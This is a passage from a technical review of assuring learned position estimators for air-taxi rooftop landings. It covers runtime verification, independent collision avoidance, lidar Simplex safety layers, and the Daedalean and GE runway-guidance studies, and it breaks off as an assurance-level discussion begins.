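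*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks each translation from specification to C. The tool converts the specification and the C program into formulas that describe how their states change at each step. It then tries to prove that corresponding states remain equivalent, so that the same inputs always trigger the same warnings with the same values. It also proves either that the C program cannot crash or that it crashes only where the specification would. These proofs are much easier than they would be for ordinary software because the generated code contains no loops or recursion and uses a fixed amount of memory.

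The checks found mistakes in Copilot, including unsafe memory use and incorrect C code. In one case, the function that returns the sign of a number gave 0 for an input of zero in the specification but 1 in the C program. The Copilot developers have fixed the reported bugs. Scott and colleagues completed the project in just under a year by building on existing tools, whereas proofs of entire compilers have usually taken teams several years.

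The proof covers the translation from the specification to C. CopilotVerifier analyses the C program in an intermediate form called LLVM bitcode, so the translation from there into the processor's instructions needs separate assurance. Scott and colleagues also distinguish verification, which establishes that the code matches the specification, from validation, which establishes that the specification expresses the intended safety property. If a developer entered an alert limit of 20 metres instead of 2, CopilotVerifier could still prove that the code matches the specification.

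## Keeping collision avoidance independent

If the monitor accepts a wrong position estimate, collision avoidance may be the only function left that can keep the air taxi away from a tower, a crane or another aircraft. Even if collision avoidance runs separate software on a separate computer, it isn't independent if it uses the same position estimate as flight control.

### How a shared position hides the danger

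Suppose an office tower's wall is 25 metres east of the pad's centre. Collision avoidance calculates the aircraft's distance from the wall by comparing the navigation filter's position estimate with a stored map. If the learned estimator's output drifts west at 1 metre per second and the filter follows it, flight control moves the real aircraft east to keep the estimated position over the pad's centre.

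When the position estimate is 4 metres off, the aircraft is 21 metres from the wall, but collision avoidance calculates 25. It would calculate 25 metres for an error of any size, because flight control holds the estimate at the centre of the pad. The filter also estimates a velocity close to zero, while the aircraft is moving towards the tower at about 1 metre per second. Collision avoidance uses the distance and closing speed to predict conflicts, so with these estimates it predicts none.

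A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would measure 21 metres to the wall, then 20 metres one second later. It can do this without a map or the aircraft's position.

Collision avoidance could instead use the copy of the navigation filter that never receives the camera's positions. This would remove the learned estimator's influence, but that copy's position estimate had a standard deviation of 2 metres between the towers. That is accurate enough to keep clear of an aircraft several hundred metres away, but too coarse to protect the three metres beside the pad.

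### Relative sensing and exchanged positions

The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes several ways to detect other aircraft. Radar and cameras sense them directly. Transponders reply to a radio interrogation, and the time the reply takes gives the distance. With ADS-B, each aircraft broadcasts the position it gets from satellite navigation.

A receiver of such broadcasts calculates the gap between two aircraft by subtracting one position from the other, so errors in both positions affect the result. If the air taxi's estimated position is 4 metres too far west, and a drone to its east reports a position 3 metres too far east, the calculated gap is 7 metres too wide. This error hardly matters when the aircraft are a kilometre apart, but it does when the drone is above the neighbouring roof.

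ADS-L, a simpler broadcast format for drones and light aircraft, also depends on satellite navigation. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) notes that the position, ground speed and direction of travel in its messages all come from satellite navigation, which the format assumes is available and reliable. The messages also give a 95 per cent bound on the accuracy of the data. Between tall buildings, a reflected signal could make both the position and its stated accuracy wrong.

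Because of such risks, a collision-avoidance system must validate ADS-B positions by transponder interrogation before using them, according to the review. Interrogation measures distance without relying on either aircraft's position estimate. It doesn't help with objects that lack transponders, such as towers, cranes and many drones.

Cameras can detect objects that don't carry a transponder, but the detection often relies on a neural network. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a system for small drones that avoids other aircraft using camera images alone. Such a system doesn't need the air taxi's position to detect an obstacle, but it makes collision avoidance depend on a learned function. Low sun could then blind both this system and the learned estimator at once, and running them on separate computers would not prevent this common-cause failure.

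| Source of the obstacle's position | What collision avoidance still depends on |
|---|---|
| Lidar or radar | Own attitude and motion, the weather, and the obstacle's size and material |
| Camera with a neural network | Training data, light and a clear lens |
| Transponder interrogation | A working transponder on the other aircraft, and the altitude it reports |
| Broadcast positions | Own position, the other aircraft's position and the radio link |
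| Stored map of buildings | Own position and an up-to-date map |

For the rooftop descent, a lidar or radar should therefore detect the nearby towers and roof edges, and collision avoidance should judge the danger from their positions relative to the aircraft. For avoiding more distant traffic, the camera-free filter can supply the air taxi's position. Stored maps are still useful for planning, but they won't show a crane that arrived that morning.

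### A landing with a lidar safety layer

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this kind for air taxis. Runtime assurance builds on co-author Lui Sha's work on the Simplex architecture. The system's mission layer contains the neural networks that detect objects and the software that plans the landing. Its safety layer uses a conventional lidar algorithm, a conventional controller and an override module, all of which developers can analyse completely.

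The lidar sits under the aircraft, with one laser pointing straight down and the others at increasing angles outwards. It rotates once every 100 milliseconds and takes a set of measurements at every degree. The algorithm calculates the slope between the points that neighbouring lasers hit. The slope stays near zero on a flat roof but jumps at the side of a box. If the slope changes by more than a set threshold, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

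An obstacle directly below needs a different test, because the algorithm assumes that the straight-down laser hits the ground. The safety layer compares that laser's measurement with the expected distance to the pad, and finds an obstacle if

aircraft altitude − pad altitude − measured distance > threshold

If the pad is still beyond the lidar's range, any returns must come from something else, and the safety layer treats them all as obstacles.

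The algorithm has known detection limits. Two neighbouring laser points on an obstacle are enough to guarantee detection, so each side of the obstacle must be at least

size = 2 × angle between lasers × distance

with the angle in radians. At a spacing of 1 degree and a distance of 20 metres, this is about 0.7 metres. A smaller obstacle may still show up at that distance, but without a guarantee. The guarantee also requires the laser light to return. Fog shortens the distance at which it holds, and the analysis excludes very absorbent or transparent surfaces, which may be a problem beside a glass tower. Wires are too thin for the guarantee to cover.

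The override module compares the two layers' results whenever either one changes:

1. It takes each obstacle that the lidar algorithm has found and checks whether the mission layer's detections adequately cover it.
2. If they don't, it checks whether the aircraft could hit the obstacle. Anything in the landing path counts as a risk. For an obstacle outside the path, the module considers where it could move and compares this with the planned trajectory.
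3. If there is a risk of collision, the module stops the descent and makes the aircraft hover.
4. If there is no such obstacle but the aircraft is close to losing control, the safety layer's controller takes over and follows the mission layer's trajectory.
5. Otherwise, the mission layer keeps control.

The collision avoidance module intervenes only when an obstacle is almost within stopping distance. This gives the mission layer as much time as possible to detect the obstacle itself and fly around it.

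### How fast the aircraft may descend

The aircraft must be able to stop within the distance D at which the lidar guarantees detection. As in the time budget for the switch, the stopping distance depends on the speed, v, the deceleration, a, and the delay before braking. Here the delay is the safety layer's longest processing time, L, and the speed limit that Bansal and colleagues use is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

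The limit has to apply even when the air looks clear, because an undetected obstacle could be just beyond D.

Their worst-case deceleration is 1.34 metres per second squared, which allows for a wind of 6 metres per second, 10 per cent extra mass and two failed engines. Under ideal conditions the aircraft can achieve 4.69, a value they capped for the passengers' comfort. With an illustrative delay of 0.2 seconds, the speed limits are:

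| Smallest obstacle to detect | Guaranteed detection distance | Limit at 1.34 m/s² | Limit at 4.69 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 20 m | 7.1 m/s | 12.8 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 8.6 m | 4.5 m/s | 8.1 m/s |

The size of the smallest obstacle affects the safe descent speed about as much as braking does. A designer who wants to guarantee that the aircraft avoids small drones has to accept a slower descent or buy a lidar with more closely spaced lasers. Near the pad, an aircraft descending at 1.5 metres per second is well below all four speed limits. Higher up, the vortex ring state may prevent it from descending at the fastest of them.

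Most flights have no failed engines, so always assuming the worst case wastes time. Bansal and colleagues therefore estimate the available deceleration during the flight. Their controller predicts how the aircraft's speed should change and treats any difference from the actual change as the effect of an unexpected force, such as wind or lost thrust. It uses this force to calculate how hard the aircraft could brake. The override module keeps a short history of these values and uses the lowest, so it responds to a drop immediately but to a recovery only after a delay.

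Simulations tested the design with NASA's model of an air taxi descending from 100 metres. Without obstacles, the estimated deceleration averaged 4.25 metres per second squared, and the landing took 34.2 per cent less time than with the worst-case value. Later runs added an obstacle 50 metres above the ground. The aircraft stopped and hovered above the obstacle when it was directly below or 2 metres to the side, and landed normally when it was 3 metres to the side, outside the landing path. There were no collisions.

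### What the landing simulations leave open

Bansal and colleagues did not implement a mission layer and instead assumed that it had missed every obstacle the lidar algorithm found. This is a fair test of whether the safety layer can stop the aircraft. But it doesn't test the comparison between the layers, so the simulations don't show how often a real network's slightly misplaced detections would cause an unnecessary hover. The obstacles were stationary, and the aircraft model covered only vertical motion.

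Estimating the deceleration in flight also creates a temporary unsafe state. Suppose the aircraft is descending at 12.8 metres per second when it loses thrust, and the available deceleration falls from 4.69 to 1.34 metres per second squared. The speed limit immediately drops to 7.1 metres per second, but the aircraft needs more than four seconds to slow to that speed. When the thrust fails, the stopping distance is 64 metres, but the lidar is guaranteed to detect obstacles only within 20 metres. Bansal and colleagues accept this risk because a collision would also require an obstacle in the aircraft's path at that moment. An air taxi with passengers could reduce the risk by always assuming that at least one engine might fail.

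If an obstacle stays on the pad and the mission layer keeps missing it, the aircraft hovers until a person intervenes, for example by remote control. With the battery in the earlier example, it could hover for little more than two minutes and still have enough energy to divert. To divert, it would have to climb, and a lidar under the aircraft can't detect a drone above it.

The safety layer also depends on one piece of shared data, the altitude estimate, which it compares with the lidar's distance reading to detect obstacles on the pad. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.7 metres and the aircraft is 30 metres above the pad, with a metre-high crate directly below. The lidar measures 29 metres, so with the correct altitude the difference is 1 metre and the layer detects the crate. If the altitude estimate is half a metre too low, the difference is only half a metre and the layer misses the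 crate. If the pad is clear but the estimate is a metre too high, the aircraft stops for an obstacle that doesn't exist.

If the learned estimator contributes to that altitude, its error can disable part of the function meant to protect against that error. The altitude should come from the camera-free filter, although half-metre accuracy is demanding for satellites and a barometer. A radar altimeter would not help, because it would also measure the distance to the top of the crate.

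### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

Runtime assurance normally keeps learned outputs out of the safety layer. This can make the safety layer very cautious, since it often has little information about the surroundings. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes relaxing this rule under certain conditions. The paper develops the idea for cars, where a lidar can detect an obstacle but can't tell whether it is in the car's lane, so a safety layer without lane information may brake for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

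In this design, information flows both ways between the safety layer and the learned components. The safety layer can send the learned planner an obstacle's location and let it propose a new path. If the path passes a verified check, the safety layer accepts it; otherwise, the safety layer brakes. This direction is fairly uncontroversial because the safety layer still makes the final decision. In the other direction, the safety layer can use a learned output, such as the position of the lane boundaries, to decide how strongly to react.

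The proof concerns one monitored function, in this case the detection of obstacles by a neural network. It represents the car's software as a graph in which arrows show how faults can spread from one function to another, and it assumes that there are no loops. Whether the safety layer may use another learned function depends on its place in the graph:

- If no chain of arrows connects it with obstacle detection in either direction, the safety layer may use it. The original guarantee still holds, meaning that a fault in obstacle detection alone can't cause a failure.
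- If its output feeds into obstacle detection, the safety layer may not use it, because one fault could then mislead both the network and the safety layer.
- If it uses the output of obstacle detection, the proof doesn't cover it, because the connection would create a loop.

The guarantee doesn't cover a simultaneous fault in lane detection and obstacle detection. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault causes a failure directly, f₂ the probability that the obstacle fault does so if nothing stops it, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both faults are present, the probability of failure is

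- f₁ with a strictly separate safety layer,
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with a safety layer that uses the lane boundaries,
- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) without a safety layer.

The paper calls the extra risk marginal, but the size of that risk depends on f₃. With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability rises from 20 per cent with strict separation to 56 per cent. Without a safety layer, it would be 92 per cent.

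The researchers tested the design on simulated cars and made the network miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car without a safety layer hit it in all ten runs, and the cars with either type of safety layer always stopped. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car finished its route in one run out of ten with the strictly separate safety layer, and in seven with the safety layer that used the lane boundaries. There were no collisions in these runs. In a separate simulation, a planner that received the obstacle's location from the safety layer found a way past it in 29 of 39 runs.

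Supporters of strict separation can object to the paper's definition of independence, which counts two functions as independent if neither feeds into the other, even when both use the same camera. In the experiments, a single network produced both the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections. Glare or an unfamiliar road could make both wrong at once, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case. The experiments don't test it either, because the researchers assumed the lane boundaries were correct.

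Bansal and colleagues reply that a car can't drive safely with faulty lane detection anyway, just as it can't with faulty brakes, and that working brakes are a routine assumption in safety arguments. The comparison is weak because manufacturers can test brakes against a specification and know a good deal about how they fail. Bansal and colleagues also acknowledge that certification standards prohibit the use of unverifiable learned outputs in the safety layer.

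Even under the relaxed rule, an air taxi's collision avoidance couldn't use the learned estimator's position to check the route, because that position helps determine the route. The rule might allow a separate network that recognises steam from a rooftop vent, so that the aircraft doesn't stop for a harmless cloud. But if that network mistook a solid object for steam, it would cancel a correct lidar warning.

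### Correcting the inputs or overriding the actions

When collision avoidance must use uncertain positions, it can still account for the uncertainty. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, compared two ways of doing this for small delivery drones. Each drone followed a fixed route and kept its distance from the others only by changing speed. Once a second, a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation, with accurate positions, chose whether to slow down, hold speed or accelerate.

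The researchers then added position errors of up to 60 metres along each axis and speed errors of up to 2 metres per second to the satellite data. They chose errors that made drones on a collision course seem further apart or seem to be separating. They ran 100 simulations for every setting, each with about 65 drones on crossing and merging routes. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever two drones came within 100 metres of each other.

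Both methods start by calculating the most dangerous situation that the uncertain data allow. With the setting that worked best, this means moving each drone 42 metres towards the other along each axis and assuming the fastest possible approach. Observation filtering gives these pessimistic positions to the network and lets it choose the action. Action filtering gives the network the original data and then checks its choice against a safety margin,

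h = d² − 100² + α (r · v)

where d is the distance between two drones in metres, r their relative position and v their relative velocity. The last term is negative when they are approaching each other, and α sets how much this counts. An action is acceptable if the margin one second later is at least 80 per cent of its current value. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest acceptable action.

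Observation filtering reduced near mid-air collisions by 90 per cent on average, from 0.24 to 0.02 per simulation:

| Degradation (0 = none, 1 = full) | Near collisions without a filter | With observation filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The average minimum separation also rose, from 250 to 375 metres. Action filtering made almost no difference, although it nearly always had an acceptable action available. With the most pessimistic positions and little actual degradation, it overrode every decision and still didn't improve safety. Zongo and Wei attribute this to the safety margin covering one second, whereas the network had learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over a longer period. An override could interrupt such a sequence. Giving more weight to the approach speed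 made the filter intervene more often, and at the highest setting the drones did worse than without a filter.

This is good evidence against adding a simple one-second rule to a network that has already learned to avoid conflicts, but much weaker evidence against overrides in general. The filter could change a drone's speed by only about 2.6 metres per second at a time, and it had no sensor of its own. The override in the landing design can stop the aircraft completely, uses a lidar that doesn't depend on satellites, and limits the speed in advance so that stopping remains possible. Zongo and Wei caution that their results do not show that action filtering is ineffective in general. Other researchers have succeeded by training the network and the safety rule together.

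Action filtering has an advantage for certification because it can provide a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on the network. The guarantee holds only if the assumptions about the size of the position errors and the other drones' movements over the next second are correct. Observation filtering offers no separate guarantee because it relies on the network to react sensibly to the pessimistic positions. A 90 per cent reduction in simulation can't replace such a guarantee for a function that must prevent a catastrophic failure condition.

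Pessimism can also reduce safety. With accurate satellite data, observation filtering raised the number of near collisions from 2 to 8 in 100 simulations. Chance may explain part of this small increase, but unnecessary braking can plausibly create new conflicts in dense traffic. Both methods also assume that the drones' headings are correct. A wrong heading could make a head-on approach look like a harmless crossing.

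An air taxi's collision avoidance could apply the same correction without a neural network, by subtracting the position uncertainty from every calculated distance. This works well for traffic. But the clearance beside the pad is three metres, so subtracting an uncertainty of four metres would make every landing look unsafe.

### Neural networks in the avoidance logic

Some researchers also want to use neural networks to choose the escape manoeuvre. ACAS X, a newer family of collision-avoidance systems, looks up its advice in precomputed tables that are too large for much of today's avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) replaced a table with small networks that performed as well in simulation. However, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed such networks together with the aircraft's motion and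 found unsafe cases.

A safety net corrects a neural network's mistakes with a lookup table that the system checks first. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built these tables for simplified open-source versions of ACAS X by comparing their networks with every entry in the original, larger tables and storing a correction for each wrong answer. The networks were right for 99.65 per cent of the entries in the horizontal version and 97.77 per cent in the vertical one. Including the corrections, the two systems needed about 5 and 223 mebibytes respectively. A full-scale system would be considerably larger.

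The combination matches the original table at every listed point, but real encounters fall between those points. The system uses the advice for the nearest listed point, and matching the table doesn't guarantee that this advice suits the actual encounter.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, question the need for a network. They tested five widely used older networks, which agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of the situations that required no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those that did. A high average can therefore hide poor performance in the situations that matter most, when the aircraft must manoeuvre. Their alternative merges repeated parts of a table into a compact diagram, which reduces each table from 944 megabytes to less than 3 without changing any of the advice. For encounters with one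 other aircraft, an exact table of this size removes most of the reason to use a network. The method can't yet handle several aircraft at once, because the diagrams leave out the scores that ACAS X needs to weigh multiple threats.

Neither method protects against a wrong position. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes PYCASX, a research system that uses neural networks of this kind. PYCASX takes its own position from GPS and the positions of other aircraft from ADS-B. If a position were wrong, its advice would suit a different encounter from the real one. Its operating conditions also exclude all structures and any altitude below 10,000 feet, so an air taxi would still need a separate system to avoid the towers around the landing pad.

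## What has been built and flown

Between September 2020 and September 2021, the FAA and Daedalean studied and flight-tested a camera-based landing system for small private aeroplanes. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the design, the flights and a partial safety assessment. The system was a prototype and is now more than five years old, but the paper is unusually open about where the learned part ended and what went wrong.

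### From camera image to landing guidance

A forward-looking camera took six 12-megapixel images a second, which the software processed in five stages:

1. A neural network looked for runways in the whole image, and a conventional tracker followed them from one image to the next.
2. Once the pilot or a flight plan had selected a runway, the software cut out that part of the image and resized it to 128 by 128 pixels.
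3. A second neural network described the runway in this smaller image with six numbers: the two coordinates of the point where the runway's sides would meet, three angles, and the distance from that point to the near end of the runway. It also output their uncertainties.
4. A conventional program used a fixed formula to convert the six numbers into the camera's position and attitude.
5. An extended Kalman filter smoothed the result, and the system displayed how far the aircraft was from its planned descent path.

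The second network was really four networks with the same structure, trained from different random starting values. The system averaged their answers and calculated the total variance as

total variance = average stated variance + variance between the four answers

If four networks each output a standard deviation of 1 pixel, and their estimates for one coordinate are 10, 11, 13 and 14, the average is 12 and the variance between the estimates is 2.5. Adding each network's own variance of 1 gives 3.5, or a standard deviation of 1.9 pixels. An unfamiliar image should make the estimates differ more and so increase the uncertainty. However, networks trained on the same images can also make the same mistake, and Balduzzi and colleagues say that a full assessment would have to study this.

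The learned part only described the image, and conventional software handled everything else, including calculating the position. A person could easily check the output because the display drew the described runway over the camera image. If the lines matched the real runway and the database was correct, the calculated position was also correct.

The six numbers left an automatic monitor with no spare measurement for the residual test that later researchers applied to runway corners. Balduzzi and colleagues had decided against using only the corners because trees can hide them and a small error in locating one can shift the calculated altitude considerably.

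Calculating the position also required the runway's width from a database, because a single camera can't distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one further away. If the stored width is 10 per cent too small, the calculated distance and height are also 10 per cent too small, but the descent angle is still correct. This kind of error occurred on the second flight.

In the rooftop descent, if the database listed the pad's markings as 10 per cent smaller than they are, an aircraft 20 metres above the pad would calculate a height of 18 metres. The residual test would miss this error because the smaller markings would look the same from 18 metres as the real ones do from 20. A separate height measurement could reveal it.

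### Two flights over Florida

On 31 March 2021, a pilot from the avionics company Avidyne flew the system in a Cessna 182, with two FAA staff invited to observe on board. The software ran under Linux on a rugged commercial computer with a graphics processor. It sent its results to a tablet and a cockpit display, so it could affect the flight path only through the pilot. The two flights totaled about three and a quarter hours and included roughly 20 approaches.

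| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Familiar runway in clear daylight | On the first approach, guidance began 1.9 nautical miles out and mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track |
| Deliberate sharp turns | The system lost the runway for a few seconds |
| Unfamiliar runway with another beside it | Good guidance on two approaches, none on two others |
| Unfamiliar runway in low sun and glare | Good guidance, with distance and height slightly too small on the first approach |
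| During and after sunset | Guidance began later as the light faded, and not at all on the final landing |
| Cruise between airports | The system briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway |

The prototype's computer could run the first network only once every 1.4 seconds. Between runs, the software used the rotation of the image to predict where the runway would appear, and this prediction failed during the sharp turns. Balduzzi and colleagues expected faster hardware to make such failures very unlikely.

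The tracker accepted a runway only after several detections in a row, which removes random false alarms. It may not remove errors like the river, because something that looks like a runway in one image will probably look like one in the next.

The system was meant for daylight, with the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon. It still gave guidance after sunset, which Balduzzi and colleagues considered useful even when the runway was barely visible. However, the FAA pilots noted that in the evening the system failed to detect the runway when they could still see it. The late approaches are encouraging evidence of robustness, but nothing on board enforced the operating limits, because the developers had switched off the unfinished detector for unfamiliar images.

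The flights do not show that the system is accurate enough to land on a roof. The researchers compared it with GPS, which they assumed was accurate to about 10 metres, more than three times the clearance beside the rooftop pad. The intended operating range ended 0.3 nautical miles (about 550 metres) before the runway. The prototype kept giving guidance until touchdown, but the researchers did not evaluate it over that final stretch.

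### Errors that last for seconds

Daedalean trained the second network with more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports, along with synthetic ones. Labelling each real image took a trained person about 20 seconds, or more than 1,100 hours in total. On new images of familiar runways, the network did almost as well as in training. On an unfamiliar runway, its errors were larger and no longer centred on zero, which suggested that it had memorised some features of the training runways.

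Balduzzi and colleagues also calculated how closely a large test could establish the network's average error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average error in operation differs from the average in a test of n images by at most

√2 σ erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function and δ is the probability that the test images are misleading. They measured each error as a multiple of its stated uncertainty and cautiously assumed a σ of 5. With a million images and a δ of about 10⁻⁸, the limit is roughly 0.03. Collecting the images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and 20 people would need about six weeks to label them.

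This calculation was only an illustration, because the project had no test set of a million images. The researchers assumed that one would give the same results as their much smaller validation set. They also excluded one runway with clearly biased errors because it would have distorted their later analysis, but a system for landing on many different roofs could not exclude the unfamiliar ones.

The errors weren't independent either. On average, they stayed correlated for about 3 seconds, or 18 images, so a million images would provide about as much information as 55,000 independent ones. The limit would then grow from 0.03 to about 0.12, though more flying could make up for this.

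Persistent errors are a bigger problem during landing. The last 5 metres of the rooftop descent take 3.3 seconds, so if a network that finds landing pads behaves similarly, one error could last most of the way to the pad.

The calculated probability of losing the runway also assumes that errors in successive images are independent. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which the first network misses the runway in a tenth of the images. If the tracker gives up after 5 consecutive misses, it has a 1.6 per cent chance of losing the runway at some point in five minutes. If it waits for 10 misses, the chance falls to 1.6 in 10 million. But 10 images cover only 1.7 seconds, and glare can easily last longer. The researchers say that a complete assessment would have to include correlations between misses.

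### The same guidance with and without a pilot

The safety assessment graded the same system both for advising a pilot who could see the runway and for guiding an autopilot with no human involved. The researchers included the second use only as an example.

| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance stops, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance stops without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
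| Guidance is wrong, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance is wrong without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring stops | Major | Catastrophic |
| DAL for both guidance and monitoring | C | A |

When the system only gives advice, the pilot monitors it and serves as the fallback. When there is no pilot, the assessment calls for an independent function that checks the guidance against other sensors. The software that flew had not gone through the avionics process for either level, because it was built for fast experimentation.

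Having a pilot on board justifies the lower level in the easier column only if the pilot actually decides whether to follow the guidance and has time to reject it. If flight control follows the learned estimate directly, the pilot may react too late, given the time budget for the switch.

### A runway system designed for level A

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system, at the strictest assurance level, that keeps an aeroplane on the runway's centreline after touchdown. The work, led by GE Aerospace for the FAA, mainly concerns the safety argument but also includes an architecture.

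The aircraft has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own channel, where a filter rejects abnormal images and a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to that line. A flight management system compares the three results, combines them with other sensor data and sends steering commands to the autopilot. As in Daedalean's design, the networks produce only estimates, and other software computes the steering commands.

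However, rejecting an image is not always safe here. Paul and colleagues grade both wrong steering and loss of steering as catastrophic, because an aeroplane rolling along a runway needs steering until it stops. If all three filters reject their images, they cause a loss of steering. The air taxi, by contrast, can climb away during most of its descent.

Three channels protect against a broken camera or a crashed program, but they may all share a weakness from training. Paul and colleagues used a small existing network trained on simulated images of morning, afternoon, night and overcast conditions. Its error score, which combines both outputs, was between 2.7 and 3.7 in daylight and 15.7 at night. If all three channels used this network, they would all become less accurate in the dark, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

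Networks trained for only one condition did even worse outside it. The morning network's score rose from 2.3 in the morning to 103 at night. This strongly supports checking operating conditions during flight.

The training images also limit the results. They came from one simulated aircraft on one simulated runway, with the camera always on the right wing, although the proposed design also needs networks for the nose and left wing. The network's creators had reduced each image to 8 by 16 pixels to keep the network simple enough for mathematical analysis. The study is useful for identifying what could fail at level A, but it doesn't show that a network can meet that level.

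The two designs compare as follows:

| | Balduzzi and colleagues | Paul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learned output | Six numbers describing the runway in the image | Distance from the centreline and heading |
| Isolation | Separate computer, connected to displays | Three channels, each with its own camera |
| Monitor | The pilot; the detector for unfamiliar images was off | An input filter in each channel and a comparison of the three results |
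| Fallback | The pilot lands visually | A human can take over in one version; the other has no human |
| DAL | C as advice, A for autonomous landing | A |
| Flight time | About 3¼ hours | None; simulated images only |

Neither study involved flying an aircraft with a neural network's output connected to its flight controls. In the taxiing trials described earlier, a network's output did control the aircraft, but only on the ground.

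### From prototypes to products

Daedalean and Avidyne first sought certification for a different product, PilotEye, which uses neural networks to detect other aircraft and show them to the pilot. According to Future Transport-News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. The FAA appears not to have issued one by late 2026. The certificate would cover traffic detection but not the landing system.

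Daedalean also developed a positioning system that is closer to the rooftop estimator. It recognises landscape features, compares them with its own map and continuously outputs position, heading and speed with their uncertainties. Warwick reports in *Leonardo Flight Tests Daedalean’s AI-Based Visual Awareness System* that the manufacturer Leonardo tested Daedalean's technology on two helicopters. Survey flights over two routes mapped hundreds of thousands of features. The system could use such a map to guide an aircraft to the area of the pad, but a route surveyed in advance is an easier test than a city where cranes and building sites change the view.

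Avionics News (2023) reported that several eVTOL air taxi companies were flight testing Daedalean's technology to see whether it suited their needs. This is weak evidence of how any of them intended to use it, because a company can test a supplier's system without having decided to connect it to flight control.

Airbus pursued learned landing guidance for larger aircraft. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, published by Airbus's innovation centre Acubed, describes using deep learning to teach an airliner test aircraft to find and navigate to a runway. The goal was to land almost anywhere without navigation equipment at the airport. Acubed considers hand-written rules for recognising runways too brittle for unfamiliar surroundings. This is a good reason to let a network interpret the image, but the network doesn't also have to control the aircraft.

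*Machine learning based visual navigation system architecture for AAM operations* proposes a visual navigation architecture for air taxis and similar aircraft, designed with certification in mind. It reviews ways of combining navigation sources, then discusses traditional certification, the emerging recommendations for AI and other factors that future rules may need to address. This design work complements the flight tests but can't replace them.

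In August 2026, New Zealand's civil aviation authority certified Merlin, a developer of autonomous flight systems, as a design organisation. The certificate lets Merlin approve certain designs internally, according to AirPro News' *Merlin Inc Earns New Zealand Part 146 Design Organization Certificate* (2026). This is an approval of the company, and it does not by itself establish that a neural network may perform a flight-critical function.

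Daedalean's priorities have since shifted. The drone developer Destinus agreed in August 2025 to buy the company for about $225 million (AIN, *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean*, 2025) and completed the purchase around the end of the year. Destinus (2026) says that Daedalean will continue its civil work, including navigation and safety-critical autonomy, while the merger speeds up defence applications. The company's announcement, republished by ASDNews (2025), lists navigation without satellites in contested areas and seekers for interceptors among those applications. Military flights could provide a lot of experience with learned navigation, but a civil regulator would still need evidence from the conditions in which air taxis carry passengers.

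## The assurance argument

A manufacturer has to argue in writing that a learned estimator can safely help guide an air taxi carrying passengers onto a roof, because flight tests of prototypes can't settle the question. The argument is commonly an assurance case, which breaks one claim about safety into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for tests, proofs or analysis to support it.

The main claim for the rooftop descent is that errors in the learned estimator cause a catastrophic failure condition at most once in a billion flight hours, and that no single failure can cause one. Four smaller claims support it, and the argument fails if any of them is false.

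| Claim | Main evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator can't disturb other partitions | Verified kernel, worst-case timing, attacks from inside the estimator's partition | Memory traffic from a shared accelerator, or the data link if the estimator has its own computer |
| The monitor detects hazardous errors in time | Verified checks, a time budget, tests with injected errors | Slow drift, and errors that shift every corner of the pad together |
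| The fallback is safe and available | Calculated recoverable states, energy reserve, flight tests of the climb | The last two metres, and a battery that allows only one diversion |
| No single cause defeats two of these protections | Analysis of shared sensors, data, power and weather | Causes that nobody has listed |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses a similar structure for a sensor that contains machine learning. Guards must detect when the system may leave its permitted envelope, and a recovery action must bring it back. The example keeps machine learning out of the guards because it could make their behaviour unverifiable, and the argument depends on having more confidence in the guards than in the sensor.

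Detection is the weakest of the four claims because nobody can list every scene in which a network will mislocate a landing pad. By contrast, engineers can state exactly which memory a partition may write to and calculate how much energy a climb takes.

### Dividing the assurance levels

ARP4754, the main industry guideline for developing civil aircraft systems, lets developers give the parts of an architecture different DALs. Fenn and colleagues describe typical allocations for a function whose failure could be catastrophic:

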